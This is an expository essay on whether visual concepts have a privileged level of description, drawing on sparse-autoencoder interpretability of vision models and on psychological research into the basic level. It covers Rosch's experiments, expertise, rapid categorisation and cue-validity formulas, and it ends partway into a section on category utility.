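# The granularity problem for visual concepts: is there a privileged level of description?

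## What the granularity problem is

A visual concept is a property or category, such as "dog", "ear" or "striped", by which people or machines group images or regions of images. Some concepts are coarse ("animal") and others are fine ("labrador"). Software that extracts concepts from photographs or neural networks can return coarser or finer ones depending on how its user sets it up. The granularity problem is the question of whether any one level of description is privileged, meaning that its status depends on the world, the model or the human mind, and not merely on the analyst's choice. Psychologists and philosophers have long argued over versions of this question. It has become a practical one in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, because researchers there now produce long lists of the concepts they find in a model.

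### One photograph of a robin

A photograph of a European robin on a branch can be labelled "robin", "bird" or "animal". A birdwatcher might add "Old World flycatcher", the family to which the species belongs. These labels all apply to the same thing and form a kind hierarchy, in which concepts are ordered by "is a kind of", so a robin is a kind of bird and a bird is a kind of animal. Each step up covers more photographs but gives less detail. Anything that fits one label also fits the labels above it, so whatever is true of every bird is true of the robin.

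The photograph also divides into parts. A feather is part of a wing and the wing is part of the bird, which gives a part hierarchy. Moving up or down this hierarchy changes which region of the image is being described. "Robin" and "animal" cover the same pixels, whereas "wing" covers fewer than "bird", and a wing is not a kind of bird. Researchers don't always keep the two hierarchies separate. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann et al., 2026) uses a looser relation between general and specific concepts, which places "tennis racket" below "tennis" although a racket is not a kind of tennis.

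A third way to describe the robin is to combine attributes. "Red breast" is narrower than both "red", which also applies to a post box, and "breast", which applies to any bird. It belongs beneath both, so the concepts don't form a single line from general to specific. Grandien and colleagues allow for this by letting a concept have several parents. Attributes can be combined without limit, and just twenty that are each either present or absent give more than a million combinations, most of which have no name in any language. We can't say how many concepts the photograph contains until someone decides which combinations qualify.

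### How software extracts concepts from a network

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into lists of numbers. Researchers often study CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the common design. The encoder cuts the image into square patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. If the patches are 16 pixels on a side, an image 224 pixels on a side yields 196 of them. A series of layers then updates each list using the others, so that the list for a patch of red feathers comes to carry information about the bird around it. The list for one patch, or for the whole image, at one layer is called an activation. In the version of DINOv3 that *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) examines, the activation for a patch has 768 numbers.

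Those numbers are hard to read one at a time, since a concept may be spread over many of them and a single number may respond to several concepts. The standard tool for getting concepts out, as Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, describe it, is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a small second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few ingredients out of a large stock:

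x ≈ x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the activation and x̂ is the rebuilt version. Each d is a direction, a list of numbers as long as x, and the n directions together are the dictionary. Each f is a weight, zero or positive, that sets how much of its direction goes into the mixture, and b is a constant offset. A latent is one unit of the SAE together with its direction. To compute the weights, the SAE subtracts b from x, multiplies the result by a learned matrix, adds learned constants and replaces every negative number with zero. For any given patch, nearly all the weights are zero, and the few latents with positive weights are called active.

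For a patch on the robin's breast, the mixture might be 2 parts of one direction and 1.5 parts of another (the figures are invented). The SAE doesn't name these directions, so a person, or now often a language model, looks at the images on which each latent is most active and decides that the first means "red" and the second "plumage".

Training adjusts the directions and the rule for computing the weights so as to make a loss, a score of how badly the SAE is doing, as small as possible. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use this one on activations from CLIP and DINOv2:

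L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total weight in use, and λ sets the trade-off between error and sparsity. Training could lower the penalty without making the mixture sparser, by shrinking the weights and lengthening the directions, so a common remedy is to hold every direction at length one. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest weights for each activation, so the analyst chooses k instead of λ.

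Neither term of the loss specifies how general a concept should be. A "red" latent and a "plumage" latent may together rebuild the breast patch about as well as a single "red breast" latent would, and the loss compares the two solutions only by their error and their total weight. The analyst sets n, the dictionary size, before training. This choice matters because a general latent in a small dictionary is often replaced by several specific ones in a larger dictionary (researchers call this feature splitting). The theory behind the method doesn't supply a value for n either. In Mencattini and colleagues' version, the linear representation hypothesis holds that activations are sparse mixtures of nearly perpendicular directions, and that there are far more directions than numbers in an activation, but it doesn't specify how many more.

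### What the analyst has to fix

For SAEs, the main settings are dictionary size and sparsity. *Structuring Sparsity* gives an idea of the range people consider reasonable. It tests dictionaries of 4,096 to 32,768 entries, with between 8 and 64 active at a time. An entry may be one direction or a block of up to 32 directions that work together. Across three methods, it tests 288 configurations on a single layer of one encoder.

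Older tools group pieces of images directly. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues cut photographs of one class into segments and cluster the segments whose activations are close together, so that each cluster stands for a concept. They cut each photograph three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to catch objects, parts and textures, and they fix the number of clusters at 25. They therefore make two decisions about granularity, the size of the segments and the number of clusters, before the network's activations influence the result.

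In segmentation, the task is to outline the region that belongs with a given point, and the corresponding choice is how large to make the outline, or mask. A click on the robin's wing might mean a few feathers, the wing or the whole bird. The widely used Segment Anything Model offers up to three masks per click, and the model in *Seeing as Humans Do* (2026) offers six. *UnSAMv2* (Yu, Darrell and Wang, 2025) opens with the question of what an object is and lets the user decide. It replaces the fixed number of masks with a continuous control that runs from 0.1 for the finest parts to 1 for the largest whole.

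Other methods have the analyst choose a level of the kind hierarchy directly. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) points out that an explanation of why a classifier labelled a photograph "husky" can pick out features of dogs in general or the fur pattern and blue eyes that distinguish huskies from other dogs. It treats the choice as depending on the user's question. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, have the user write the list of candidate concepts. They describe one neuron in a bird classifier first by species, colours and shapes, and then by body parts. The procedure in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) splits a concept into sub-concepts when a person doesn't understand it, so that person's understanding determines where the splitting stops.

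Dictionary size sets the total number of concepts, and mask size sets how much of the image each concept covers. Neither corresponds neatly to a step in the hierarchy of kinds. For example, doubling the dictionary size might split "bird" into "robin" and "sparrow", or it might keep "bird" and add "bicycle".

### What could privilege a level

The strongest claim would be that the structure of the world determines which level of description is privileged. Philosophers discuss this under the heading of natural kinds, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines as groupings that reflect the structure of the natural world rather than the interests and actions of human beings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* contrasts gold, whose members share an atomic structure, with "footwear under $100", which reflects a buyer's budget. "Robin" is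 an awkward case. The American robin is named for its reddish-orange breast, which resembles the European robin's, but it is a thrush and the two are not closely related. Grouping by ancestry would separate them, while grouping by everyday English name or breast colour would put them together.

Human minds might also privilege a level. People tend to name and recognise things at a middle level of the hierarchy of kinds, such as "dog" or "chair", which psychologists call the basic level. That preference could reflect real divisions in the world. It could equally come from the limits of human memory or from what people need to talk about, in which case a machine would have no particular reason to share it.

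The remaining possibility is that a particular model's workings privilege a level. A network might sort its inputs into groups that match no species and no English word, such as small reddish patches against green, because those groups help with the task it learned. That level would be a fact about the network, and another network might have a different one. These claims are easy to confuse. If an SAE's latents line up well with English nouns, that is some evidence of a match with human categories, but it does not show whether the encoder itself relies on categories of that size.

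### Five tests for a privileged level

Grandien and colleagues observe that the field has not agreed on what requirements a meaningful hierarchy of concepts should satisfy. Even a well-formed hierarchy would not settle whether one level of description is privileged, since it could have many levels with none of them special. Five tests bear on whether any level is privileged.

1. **Some measure peaks at that level.** The level should score higher on some relevant quantity than the levels above and below it. A quantity that simply improves as concepts get finer picks out nothing. The best achievable reconstruction error of an SAE is like this: for a given number of active latents, a larger dictionary can contain every direction of a smaller one, so its best error is never worse.

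2. **The peak survives changes in the analyst's settings.** Measures that do have a peak usually trade one thing against another, such as detail against economy, and the peak can move when the exchange rate changes. It can also depend on what was on offer. La Rosa and Gilpin's algorithm can select the level whose concepts best overlap with a neuron's active regions, but it selects from lists that the user wrote.

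3. **Independent learners arrive at it.** The learners might be people from different cultures or networks with different designs. They might also be SAEs that started from different random numbers, a comparison that *Beyond SAEs* (2026) makes. Agreement counts for less when the learners had the same teacher. Any number of networks will converge on species if their training labels were the names of species.

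4. **The system uses it in its computation.** An analyst may be able to read "bird" off an activation that the rest of the network never uses in that form. The way to find out is to intervene. In an example from Stevens and colleagues, one latent of an SAE for a bird classifier stands for blue plumage, and the experimenter suppresses it and checks whether the predicted species changes. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, write the change as x′ = x + (γ − 1)fᵢdᵢ, which removes latent i when γ is 0, leaves the activation alone when γ is 1 and doubles the latent's contribution when γ is 2. They then turn the altered activations back into an image to see what has changed. To favour one level, such experiments would have to show that concepts at that level account for the network's behaviour better than coarser or finer ones do.

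5. **It supports inference to new cases better than other levels do.** Somebody who learns a fact about one robin can extend it to other robins, to birds or to animals. Extending it to all animals will often be a mistake. Extending it only to European robins is safer, but it says nothing about the next species, which somebody would have to study separately. A fair comparison has to count both how often the predictions are right and how many cases they reach.

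Some tests matter more for some kinds of privilege than for others. A level that is privileged because of how the world is structured should support inference, and unrelated learners should find it. A level that is privileged only within one network could fail both tests and still be real, provided the network computes with it. None of the tests requires concepts to be indivisible, so "bird" could be privileged even though birds have wings. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025), a paper about language models, describes a stricter ideal, a canonical set of units that is unique, complete and atomic (not further divisible).

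### Why the answer matters for interpretability

People who audit a model or a dataset want to know which concepts are in it. *ConceptScope* (2025), which looks for bias in image datasets, describes writing a concept list of suitable granularity by hand as laborious and subjective, and uses an SAE to discover the concepts automatically. But the analyst still chooses the SAE's dictionary size. If no level of description is privileged, a list of "the concepts in this model" reflects that choice as well as the model.

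Granularity can affect what an audit finds. Suppose a classifier recognises robins partly by the snow in the background, because many of its training photographs came from Christmas cards. An auditor with a "snow" latent could catch this, while one whose nearest concept was "outdoor scene" might well miss it, and both could truthfully report that they had checked the background. Granularity also affects attempts to control a model. An engineer who wants to suppress "bird" has one latent to adjust if the dictionary contains a general one, but perhaps several hundred to find and adjust if it contains only species.

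## The basic level in human categorisation

Most English speakers who glance at the photograph of the robin will call it a bird, though "animal" is just as true and "robin" is more informative. "Bird" is at the basic level; psychologists call the levels above it superordinate and the levels below it subordinate. Much of the evidence comes from *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976), which reports twelve experiments on how people describe, handle, recognise and name everyday things. The researchers were arguing against the view, then common in psychology and anthropology, that a child first encounters the world as a continuum, which language then divides into categories. If that were so, any level should serve as well as another, and a community's choice of level would be an accident of its history.

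### Attributes, movements and outlines

The researchers built nine hierarchies of categories, each with three levels. For example, "furniture" included "chair", "table" and "lamp", and "chair" included "kitchen chair" and "living-room chair". Six hierarchies covered musical instruments, fruit, tools, clothing, furniture and vehicles, and the other three covered trees, fish and birds. For those three, the researchers took the middle level from the anthropologist Brent Berlin, who had argued that the natural groupings of organisms lie at roughly the level of the genus. They therefore expected "oak", "trout" and "sparrow" to give results like those for "chair".

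In the first experiment, 200 students listed every attribute they could think of for the things named. Twenty students saw each name, and an attribute counted only if at least six of them listed it. Seven judges then reviewed the lists, and the researchers added or removed an attribute only when all seven agreed. After that, "furniture" had no attributes left. "Chair" had eight, including legs, a seat, a back and holding people, and "kitchen chair" added none. The six non-biological hierarchies averaged 1.7 shared attributes at the top level, 8.7 in the middle and 10.3 at the bottom. Vehicles fit the pattern least well, since "sports car" and other terms at its level had five more attributes than "car" and its equivalents.

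Because the students worked from names, they might only have been reporting what they knew about words. To check this, two paid volunteers listed the attributes of real objects, looking at 20 examples of each in homes, shops, the street and, for fish, an aquarium. Their lists contained every attribute on the judges' lists and about one more per item.

In the second experiment, another 200 students described in detail the muscle movements they make when they use each object. Two descriptions matched only if the same body part made the same movement at the same point in the same activity. For example, bending the knees to sit down on a chair did not match bending them to put one's feet on a desk. The students shared only one movement for furniture in general, but an average of 11.7 for chairs, tables and lamps, and only slightly more (12.3) for narrower categories such as kitchen chairs and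 floor lamps.

Both of those measures pass through language, so the third experiment compared shapes directly. The researchers gathered at least 100 pictures of each of 16 kinds of thing, including shirts, trucks, cats and beds, and drew four of each at random from the usable ones. They traced the outlines, scaled them to equal area and laid one over another. For two outlines A and B the score was

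overlap = (area inside both) / (area inside A only + area inside B only)

In 15 of the 16 comparisons, outlines of the same kind of object, such as two shirts, overlapped more than outlines of different kinds in the same broader category, such as a shirt and a shoe. For six of the kinds, the random draw produced pairs from recognisable subordinate classes, such as two sports cars and two sedans. These pairs overlapped even more in five of the six kinds, but the gain was always much smaller than the gain from "vehicle" to "car".

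The fourth experiment used the same tracings to make averages, with each new line running midway between two old ones. Twenty students saw averages of two things of the same basic kind. They typically chose the right superordinate category, from a list of eight, for 27 of the 32 drawings and gave the right basic name for 25. Twenty others saw averages of two different basic kinds in the same category, such as a car and a motorcycle, and typically chose the right category for only 11. They did no better than chance when they couldn't recognise either of the original objects. Cars therefore seem to have a recognisable average shape that vehicles as a whole lack. Averages of two sports cars were no easier to recognise than averages of a sports car and a sedan.

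### Recognising, naming and sorting

The remaining experiments tested whether people use this level. In the best known, 45 students in three groups heard a name, saw a colour photograph half a second later, and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. They confirmed basic names in 535 milliseconds on average, superordinate names in 591 and subordinate names in 659. Rosch and colleagues concluded that people first recognise a chair as a chair. They suggested that people then infer that it is furniture, and look again to see what sort of chair it is.

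Two further experiments tested whether hearing a name first helps people perceive a picture. In one, 80 students saw a card for 200 milliseconds and tried to say which side had a picture behind a mask of coloured shapes. They were right 81% of the time with no name, 90% with the basic name and 88% with the subordinate name. The superordinate name did not help, and the drop to 69% with it was not statistically reliable. In the other experiment, students judged whether two pictures were identical. Hearing the basic name first cut their response time for identical photographs from 601 to 554 milliseconds. A subordinate name had about the same effect, and a superordinate name did not help.

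In a free-naming task, 60 students got packets of pictures that superordinate names were enough to tell apart, 20 got packets that required basic names, and 10 got packets that required subordinate names. Students in all three conditions used basic names almost every time (532, 533 and 530 out of about 540 names per condition). Word frequency doesn't explain this, because the superordinate word was the more common one in written English in 9 of 15 comparisons. Ignorance of the subordinate names doesn't explain it either, at least for the artefacts and fruit, since students matched 32 of the 36 subordinate names to their pictures without error.

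Children also sorted more accurately at the basic level than at the superordinate level. Given three pictures and asked which two were the same kind of thing, three-year-olds were right 99% of the time when the pair was two cats or two cars, and 55% when it was a cat and a fish or a car and a train. Guessing would give 33%. Only 65% of their explanations for the basic pairs included the right name, so they were not just matching things they called by the same word. In a harder task, sorting 16 pictures into four groups, all but one child in kindergarten and one in first grade succeeded at the basic level, while half of each grade succeeded at the superordinate level. Rosch and colleagues also examined early recordings of one child, Sarah, and found that her nouns for these things were almost all basic. They then interviewed four fluent users of American Sign Language, which has fewer fixed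 signs for objects than English has words, and found that the fixed signs it does have are the basic ones.

| What Rosch and colleagues measured | Superordinate | Basic | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared attributes, six non-biological hierarchies | 1.7 | 8.7 | 10.3 |
| Shared movements, same hierarchies | 1.7 | 17.7 | 17.4 |
| Finding a masked picture after hearing its name | 69% | 90% | 88% |
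| Time to confirm a name | 591 ms | 535 ms | 659 ms |
| Names with a settled sign in American Sign Language, same hierarchies | 33% | 90% | 8% |

### The surprise with birds, fish and trees

The table leaves out the living things because the prediction failed for them. "Bird" already had 14 shared attributes, and going down to "cardinal", "eagle" and "sparrow" raised the average only to 16. "Sparrow", for example, added "small" and "brown". For "tree" and "fish", the supposed basic levels likewise added between one and two attributes. The movements showed the same pattern, and the signers had settled signs for all three top names but few for the names beneath them. From the fifth experiment onwards, the researchers either dropped the living things or treated "bird", "fish" and "tree" as basic.

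They considered two explanations. The first was that Berlin had the level wrong. A field guide to North American trees shows that oaks and maples, across all their species, overlap in overall shape, leaf shape and seed type, so these features do not neatly define a genus. Berlin replied that nobody who classifies plants for a living meets all the species. Villagers deal with the few that grow near them, and among those the oaks may well be clearly distinct from the maples.

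The other explanation was that the students, who lived in cities, didn't know enough. Rosch and colleagues mostly favoured this explanation. English has plenty of single words for genera of tree, fish and bird, and nothing comparable for types of chair or shirt, which suggests that its speakers once drew their main distinctions at a lower level. They concluded that biological hierarchies probably have two possible basic levels, and that their students could use only the higher one. This preserves the theory, but it also means that the structure of the world allows more than one basic level, and which one a person uses depends on what they know.

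### Why there should be a basic level at all

Rosch states the theory most fully in *Principles of Categorization* (1978). She starts from two pressures on any system of categories. A category is more useful the more we can predict from membership in it, which favours fine distinctions. But the point of categorising is to ignore differences that don't matter, which favours coarse ones. On their own, these competing pressures don't pick out an obvious best level.

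On Rosch's account, one level is privileged because attributes come in bundles. Suppose that animals varied in ten attributes, each present or absent, and that all 1,024 combinations were equally common. Knowing that an animal had feathers would not help you predict whether it had wings, and no way of grouping the animals would be better than any other. Real animals occupy a small part of the space of possible combinations, in clumps with gaps between them. Feathers go with wings and beaks, and fur mostly doesn't. The category "animal" merges several clumps, so it loses most of the predictions that "bird" supports. "Sparrow" adds few predictions, because sparrows share nearly all their attributes with other birds. The best level therefore consists of the most inclusive categories that each still fall within one clump. Rosch expresses this through cue validity, roughly how reliably a category's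 attributes indicate that category rather than its neighbours.

The best support for the theory is that largely unrelated measures agree. Averaged outlines of objects become recognisable at the same level where people start to make the same movements, which a convention about words would not explain. Rosch and colleagues add that knowledge can lead people to ignore or exaggerate a correlation between attributes, but cannot create one that isn't in the world. They mean the world as humans perceive it; a dog, with its better sense of smell and different body, would find other groups of correlated attributes.

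By 1978 Rosch had doubts about where the attributes come from. Some attributes the students listed make sense only to someone who already has the category. One has to know what a chair is before part of it counts as a seat. A piano is "large" only for a piece of furniture, and "you eat on it" assumes a good deal of knowledge about human life. People may therefore define attributes partly to make their existing categories look distinct, which would make the attribute counts somewhat circular. This objection applies much less to the outline measurements, because a computer compared the outlines, but they cover only 16 kinds of thing in standard poses.

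She also grants that context shifts the level. Somebody choosing among chairs in a furniture shop will not think of each one as "chair". She answers that the basic level is the level that suits most situations in which an object appears, and that people in a laboratory imagine a normal situation when the experimenter gives none. In a small pilot study, she asked students to list the events of their day, and they chose units such as making coffee or taking a shower. Getting dressed involves clothes in general, but its steps involve trousers, a sweater and shoes, which are basic-level objects. If that is right, the basic level depends on the size of human activities as well as on how attributes cluster.

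### Experts

One participant in the 1976 experiments, a former aircraft mechanic, listed far more attributes for aeroplanes than anyone else. He pictured their undersides and engines, while the students pictured the top or side. Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, followed up this observation with experiments on dog experts and birdwatchers, twelve of each per experiment, all with at least ten years' experience. Each group served as the novices for the other group's animals, so any difference had to come from knowledge of the subject rather than a general difference between experts and students.

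When the birdwatchers listed features, they gave about eight for "bird" (counting behaviours, parts, and size or colour) and about eight new ones for each species. The dog experts also gave about eight for "bird", but only about six new ones for each species. Expertise had added features at the lower level but not at the basic level. It shifted naming further towards the lower level. Birdwatchers called a pictured bird by its species name 74% of the time. Dog experts called a pictured dog by its breed name 40% of the time, perhaps because they mostly train and breed one or two breeds and seldom need to identify an unfamiliar dog quickly. Outside their own subjects, the two groups together used the more specific name on 21% of trials.

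Expertise also changed the speed of recognition. Birdwatchers confirmed a bird's species almost as quickly as they confirmed "bird" (635 and 616 milliseconds), but they took longer to confirm a dog's breed than "dog" (731 and 638). Dog experts were slightly quicker to confirm the breed (608) than "dog" (630). These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone must recognise an object at the basic level before recognising it at a more specific one.

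Tanaka and Taylor nevertheless defend a fixed basic level. They point out that Rosch's criteria identify the most inclusive level at which things look alike, and that dogs share an overall shape for both experts and novices. On their reading, expertise makes the subordinate level easier to reach but does not create a second basic level. They acknowledge that "basic level" then has two meanings: the level at which perceived similarity sets in and the level that people prefer to use. The two coincide only in people without special knowledge.

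### Penguins and the entry level

Atypical members of a category also complicate the idea of a basic level, even for non-experts. In experiments published in 1984, Jolicoeur, Gluck and Kosslyn introduced the term entry level for the level at which a person first categorises an object. *Flexibility of emerging face categorization at different levels of abstraction* (2021) describes this level as the first contact between perception and stored knowledge. The entry level was the basic level for most objects, but a more specific level for atypical ones. For example, people confirm that a penguin is a penguin faster than they confirm that it is a bird. Rosch and colleagues had predicted this, suggesting that penguins and beanbag chairs might form basic categories of their own.

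Tanaka and Taylor favour an explanation by Murphy and Brownell that covers both penguins and experts. A category is easy to reach when it is both specific, so that membership tells you a lot, and distinctive, so that its members don't resemble those of neighbouring categories. "Animal" is distinctive but not very specific. "Sparrow" is specific, but sparrows look much like other small birds. "Bird" is reasonably specific and distinctive. "Penguin" is both as well, because a penguin looks like no other bird, and a birdwatcher's knowledge makes "sparrow" distinctive too. The account therefore predicts a preferred level for each category rather than one level for a whole hierarchy. It predicts the usual basic level when members are typical and the viewer is not an expert.

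### Folk biology and inference

Berlin's fieldwork raised the possibility that city students were unusual in identifying plants at the level of "tree". Tanaka and Taylor report two studies of the Tzeltal Maya in Mexico that also suggest this. Tzeltal speakers, who farm and need to tell kinds of tree apart more than the students do, usually identify a plant at the level of "oak" rather than "tree". Their children learn such names before more inclusive ones.

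People use categories for inference as well as naming. Coley, Medin and Atran (1997) told Itza' Maya villagers in Guatemala and students in the United States that all members of some group of plants or animals had a property, such as being susceptible to a disease, and asked how likely it was that a wider group had it too. Both the villagers and the students generalised confidently up to the level of "oak" or "robin", and their confidence fell sharply beyond it. The students would be expected to generalise confidently up to "tree" and "bird", since they name things at that level and can list few additional features below it.

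The students therefore name and reason at different levels. They appear to expect robins to have much in common under the surface, even when they can't say what. That expectation might come from language, since names like "white oak" and "red oak" identify both trees as kinds of oak, or from a general belief that species have hidden natures. In either case, counting the attributes people can list would not have revealed it.

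### Spotting the animal before the dog

The most direct challenge to the basic level comes from the speed of categorisation. *Rapid gist perception of meaningful real-life scenes* (2015) describes the experiment that began this line of work, in which people saw photographs for 20 milliseconds and responded if there was an animal. They were right 94% of the time, and their brain responses to scenes with and without animals diverged about 150 milliseconds after the picture appeared. That leaves very little time to recognise a dog first and then infer that it is an animal.

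*The Time-Course of Visual Categorizations* (Macé, Joubert and colleagues, 2009) compared the levels with the same method. Participants held a finger on a button and lifted it when a scene, flashed for 26 milliseconds, contained the target. The target was any animal in some blocks and a bird or a dog in others, and each person saw each picture only once. In the bird experiment, participants took 394 milliseconds on average to respond to "animal" and 434 to "bird". In the dog experiment, they took 386 for "animal" and 452 for "dog". Over 90% of the false alarms came from other animals, and they depended on the target. People looking for dogs responded wrongly to 38.5% of bears, compared with 6% for people looking for birds.

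A second experiment traced the delay to having to tell dogs from similar things. People took 478 milliseconds to react to a dog when all the pictures without dogs showed other animals, 459 when half of them did, and 391 when none did, which was practically the same as for "animal" (395). *Ultra Rapid Object Categorization* (2013), which used a forced choice between two options and controlled how similar the categories were, also found an advantage for the superordinate level and none for the basic one.

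Macé and colleagues attribute the older results to the time it takes to find a word. They propose that the visual system first forms a coarse representation, which is enough to identify something as an animal, and then refines it. Tasks with names draw on a later stage, when the finer representation is ready and "dog" is the easiest word to find. They mention recordings from neurons in the human temporal lobe that respond both to a celebrity's picture and to the written name, but only after about 300 milliseconds, long after the first signs of sorting by category. Their account is also consistent with findings from patients with advanced semantic dementia, who gradually lose their knowledge of what things are and categorise pictures more accurately at the superordinate level than at the basic one.

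A defender of the basic level can accept all this and say that detection and recognition are different. A person may need only a few telltale features, such as eyes or legs, to lift a finger for "animal", and could do so without having categorised the thing in any richer sense. Potter and Hagmann (2014), in *Banana or fruit?*, looked for a basic-level advantage under time pressure. They pointed out that most studies of speed had used very few categories, sometimes only animals, and they used 28. Participants saw six pictures in a row, each for between 13 and 80 milliseconds, and said whether the row had contained a named target, such as a tiger or a four-footed animal.

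When the name came first, people did better with basic names than with superordinate ones at almost every duration. Across two versions of the experiment, one with written names and one with spoken names, their average sensitivity, which corrects for guessing, was 1.51 for basic names and 1.15 for superordinate ones. In the spoken version, people did better with the basic name in 23 of the 28 categories. Because "tiger" might simply give people a better idea of what to look for, the researchers also tested giving the name only after the pictures had gone. If people grasped the superordinate category first, they should often have been able to confirm "four-footed animal" without being able to say which animal it was. This rarely happened more often than expected from guessing. Accuracy for the two levels was close in this condition, as expected if people recognised the tiger and inferred that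 it was a four-footed animal.

The two sets of results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. In the 1976 verification experiment, every wrong name came from a different superordinate category, so a student looking at a chair might have to reject "apple" but never "table". Macé and colleagues found no difference between "dog" and "animal" in the corresponding condition. The remaining advantage of 56 milliseconds for basic names could well come from the words. Potter and Hagmann's rows mixed objects with assorted scenes, which also makes a tiger easier to find than it would be among other large mammals. Which level comes first therefore depends a good deal on what the viewer has to rule out and on whether the task involves a name.

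### How the basic level does on three of the tests

The first of the five tests is whether some measure peaks at the level in question. For people without special knowledge, free naming peaks overwhelmingly at the basic level, and so does the speed of confirming a name. Measures of what category members have in common mostly do not peak there. Attribute counts and outline overlap keep rising below the basic level, only more slowly, and Rosch and colleagues depict the basic level as an elbow in a curve. The position of the elbow depends on which levels the researcher includes. If "seating" were inserted between "furniture" and "chair", part of the jump now assigned to "chair" would go to "seating".

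Naming again does better than speed on the second test, whether the peak survives a change of settings. People still gave basic names 530 times out of 540 when the packet of pictures called for subordinate ones. The basic level's speed advantage disappeared or reversed when experimenters removed the words or changed the pictures that people had to reject. Expertise and local ways of life also shift the preferred level, but these are facts about the person, not choices of the analyst. They are evidence against a single basic level for all people, but each person could still have a basic level in each subject.

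The fifth test, inference to new cases, gives different results for furniture and tools than for living things. For furniture and tools, the attribute lists indirectly support the basic level. Learning that an unseen object is a chair lets you predict eight things about it, while "furniture" lets you predict almost nothing, and "kitchen chair" adds no further predictions but covers fewer objects. This support is only indirect because the lists record what people already believe, not how they extend a newly learned fact. Coley, Medin and Atran did ask about new facts for living things, and the favoured level was lower than the one students use in naming. Their findings imply that a student who calls the photograph "a bird" would extend a newly discovered disease to other robins far more readily than to birds in general.

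## Formulas meant to pick out the basic level

Rosch explained the basic level in words, by how attributes cluster. A formula for this idea would let anyone with a list of objects and their features calculate the basic level without asking people to name anything. Psychologists have proposed several formulas, most of which combine the same two probabilities in different ways.

One convenient test case is a set of invented tools that Gregory Murphy and Edward Smith taught people to classify in 1982. *Debunking the Basic Level* (Gosselin and Schyns, 1997) reduces the design to eight tools in three levels. The top level has two categories of four tools, pounders and cutters. The middle level has four categories of two, which we can call hammers, bricks, knives and pizza cutters (the participants learned nonsense names). At the bottom, each tool is its own category. Each top category has one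 distinctive feature, its function. Each middle category has three, the shapes of its handle, shaft and head, and each single tool has one, such as a wider head. Tools inherit the features of the categories above them, so each tool has five features, and there are 22 different features in all. People confirmed a tool's middle-level name fastest, in 678 milliseconds, against 723 for the bottom level and 879 for the top (Corter and Gluck, 1992, *Explaining Basic Categories*).

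### Cue validity and Murphy's objection

The cue validity of a feature f for a category c, written P(c|f), is the probability that a thing belongs to c given that it has f. A beak has high cue validity for "bird" because few other things have one. Rosch and colleagues defined the cue validity of a whole category as the sum of its features' cue validities, and expected this sum to be highest at the basic level.

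Murphy objected in 1982 that the sum can never be higher for a narrower category than for one that contains it. Every hammer is a pounder, so a tool with any given feature is at least as likely to be a pounder as a hammer. Since this is true of every feature, the sum for pounders must be at least as high as the sum for hammers.

The eight tools show the effect. Pounders have 11 features between them, and no cutter has any of these, so each contributes 1 and the total is 11. For hammers, the three shapes and the two single-tool features contribute 1 each, but the pounding function contributes only 0.5 because half of the pounding tools are bricks. The total is 5.5. For a single hammer, the pounding function contributes 0.25, the three shapes contribute 1.5 together, and the tool's own feature contributes 1, for a total of 2.75. This ranking doesn't depend on what the features are. The cue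 validities of any feature add up to 1 across all the categories at one level, so the average total is the number of features divided by the number of categories.

Rosch and colleagues anticipated this difficulty in a footnote. They conceded that a true probability would always favour the most inclusive category, but replied that their measure counts only the attributes common to a category's members. On that reading, "pounder" scores 1, "hammer" 3.5 and a single hammer 2.75, so the middle level scores highest. But this reading requires deciding how widely members must share an attribute for it to count as common. If half the members are enough, the six shapes found among pounders count too, "pounder" scores 7 and "hammer" 5.5, and the top level again scores highest.

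### Category validity and collocation

Category validity, P(f|c), is the reverse probability, the chance that a member of c has feature f. It is higher for categories whose members are alike, so it tends to favour the narrowest level. A robin, for example, is more likely to be able to fly than a bird chosen at random. Averaged over the features found anywhere in a category, it comes to 0.45 for the pounders, 0.83 for the hammers and 1 for a single tool, which has all the features in its category. Adding instead of averaging gives 5 at every level, because every tool has five features. In *Information, Uncertainty, and the Utility of Categories*, Gluck and Corter (1985) tried category validity on three sets of drawings and found that it didn't separate the levels in any of them either.

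Since cue validity favours broad categories and category validity favours narrow ones, some combination of the two might peak in between. In 1983 Jones proposed their product, P(f|c) × P(c|f), which he called collocation. The shape of a hammer's handle scores 1 for "hammer", because all hammers have it and nothing else does. It scores 0.5 for "pounder", because only half the pounders have it, and 0.5 for one of the two hammers, because the other has it too.

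Jones assigned each feature to the category for which its product was highest, then counted the features assigned to each category. For the eight tools, the counts are 1, 3 and 1 from top to bottom, so his method picks the middle level. Adding up the products instead gives 5, 4.5 and 2.75, which would pick the top level.

Corter and Gluck report that even Jones's counting rule picks the top level for these tools, while Gosselin and Schyns find that it picks the middle. The results differ because Corter and Gluck compare the levels along one branch at a time, for example from pounder to hammer to a single hammer. A brick's handle then counts towards "pounder", since hammers don't have it. Gosselin and Schyns compare all the categories at once, so the same handle counts towards "brick". A formula can therefore pick different levels for the same objects even when their features are agreed.

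### Category utility

Gluck and Corter started from what categories are for. They asked how much better someone could guess the features of an object they can't see if they knew its category.

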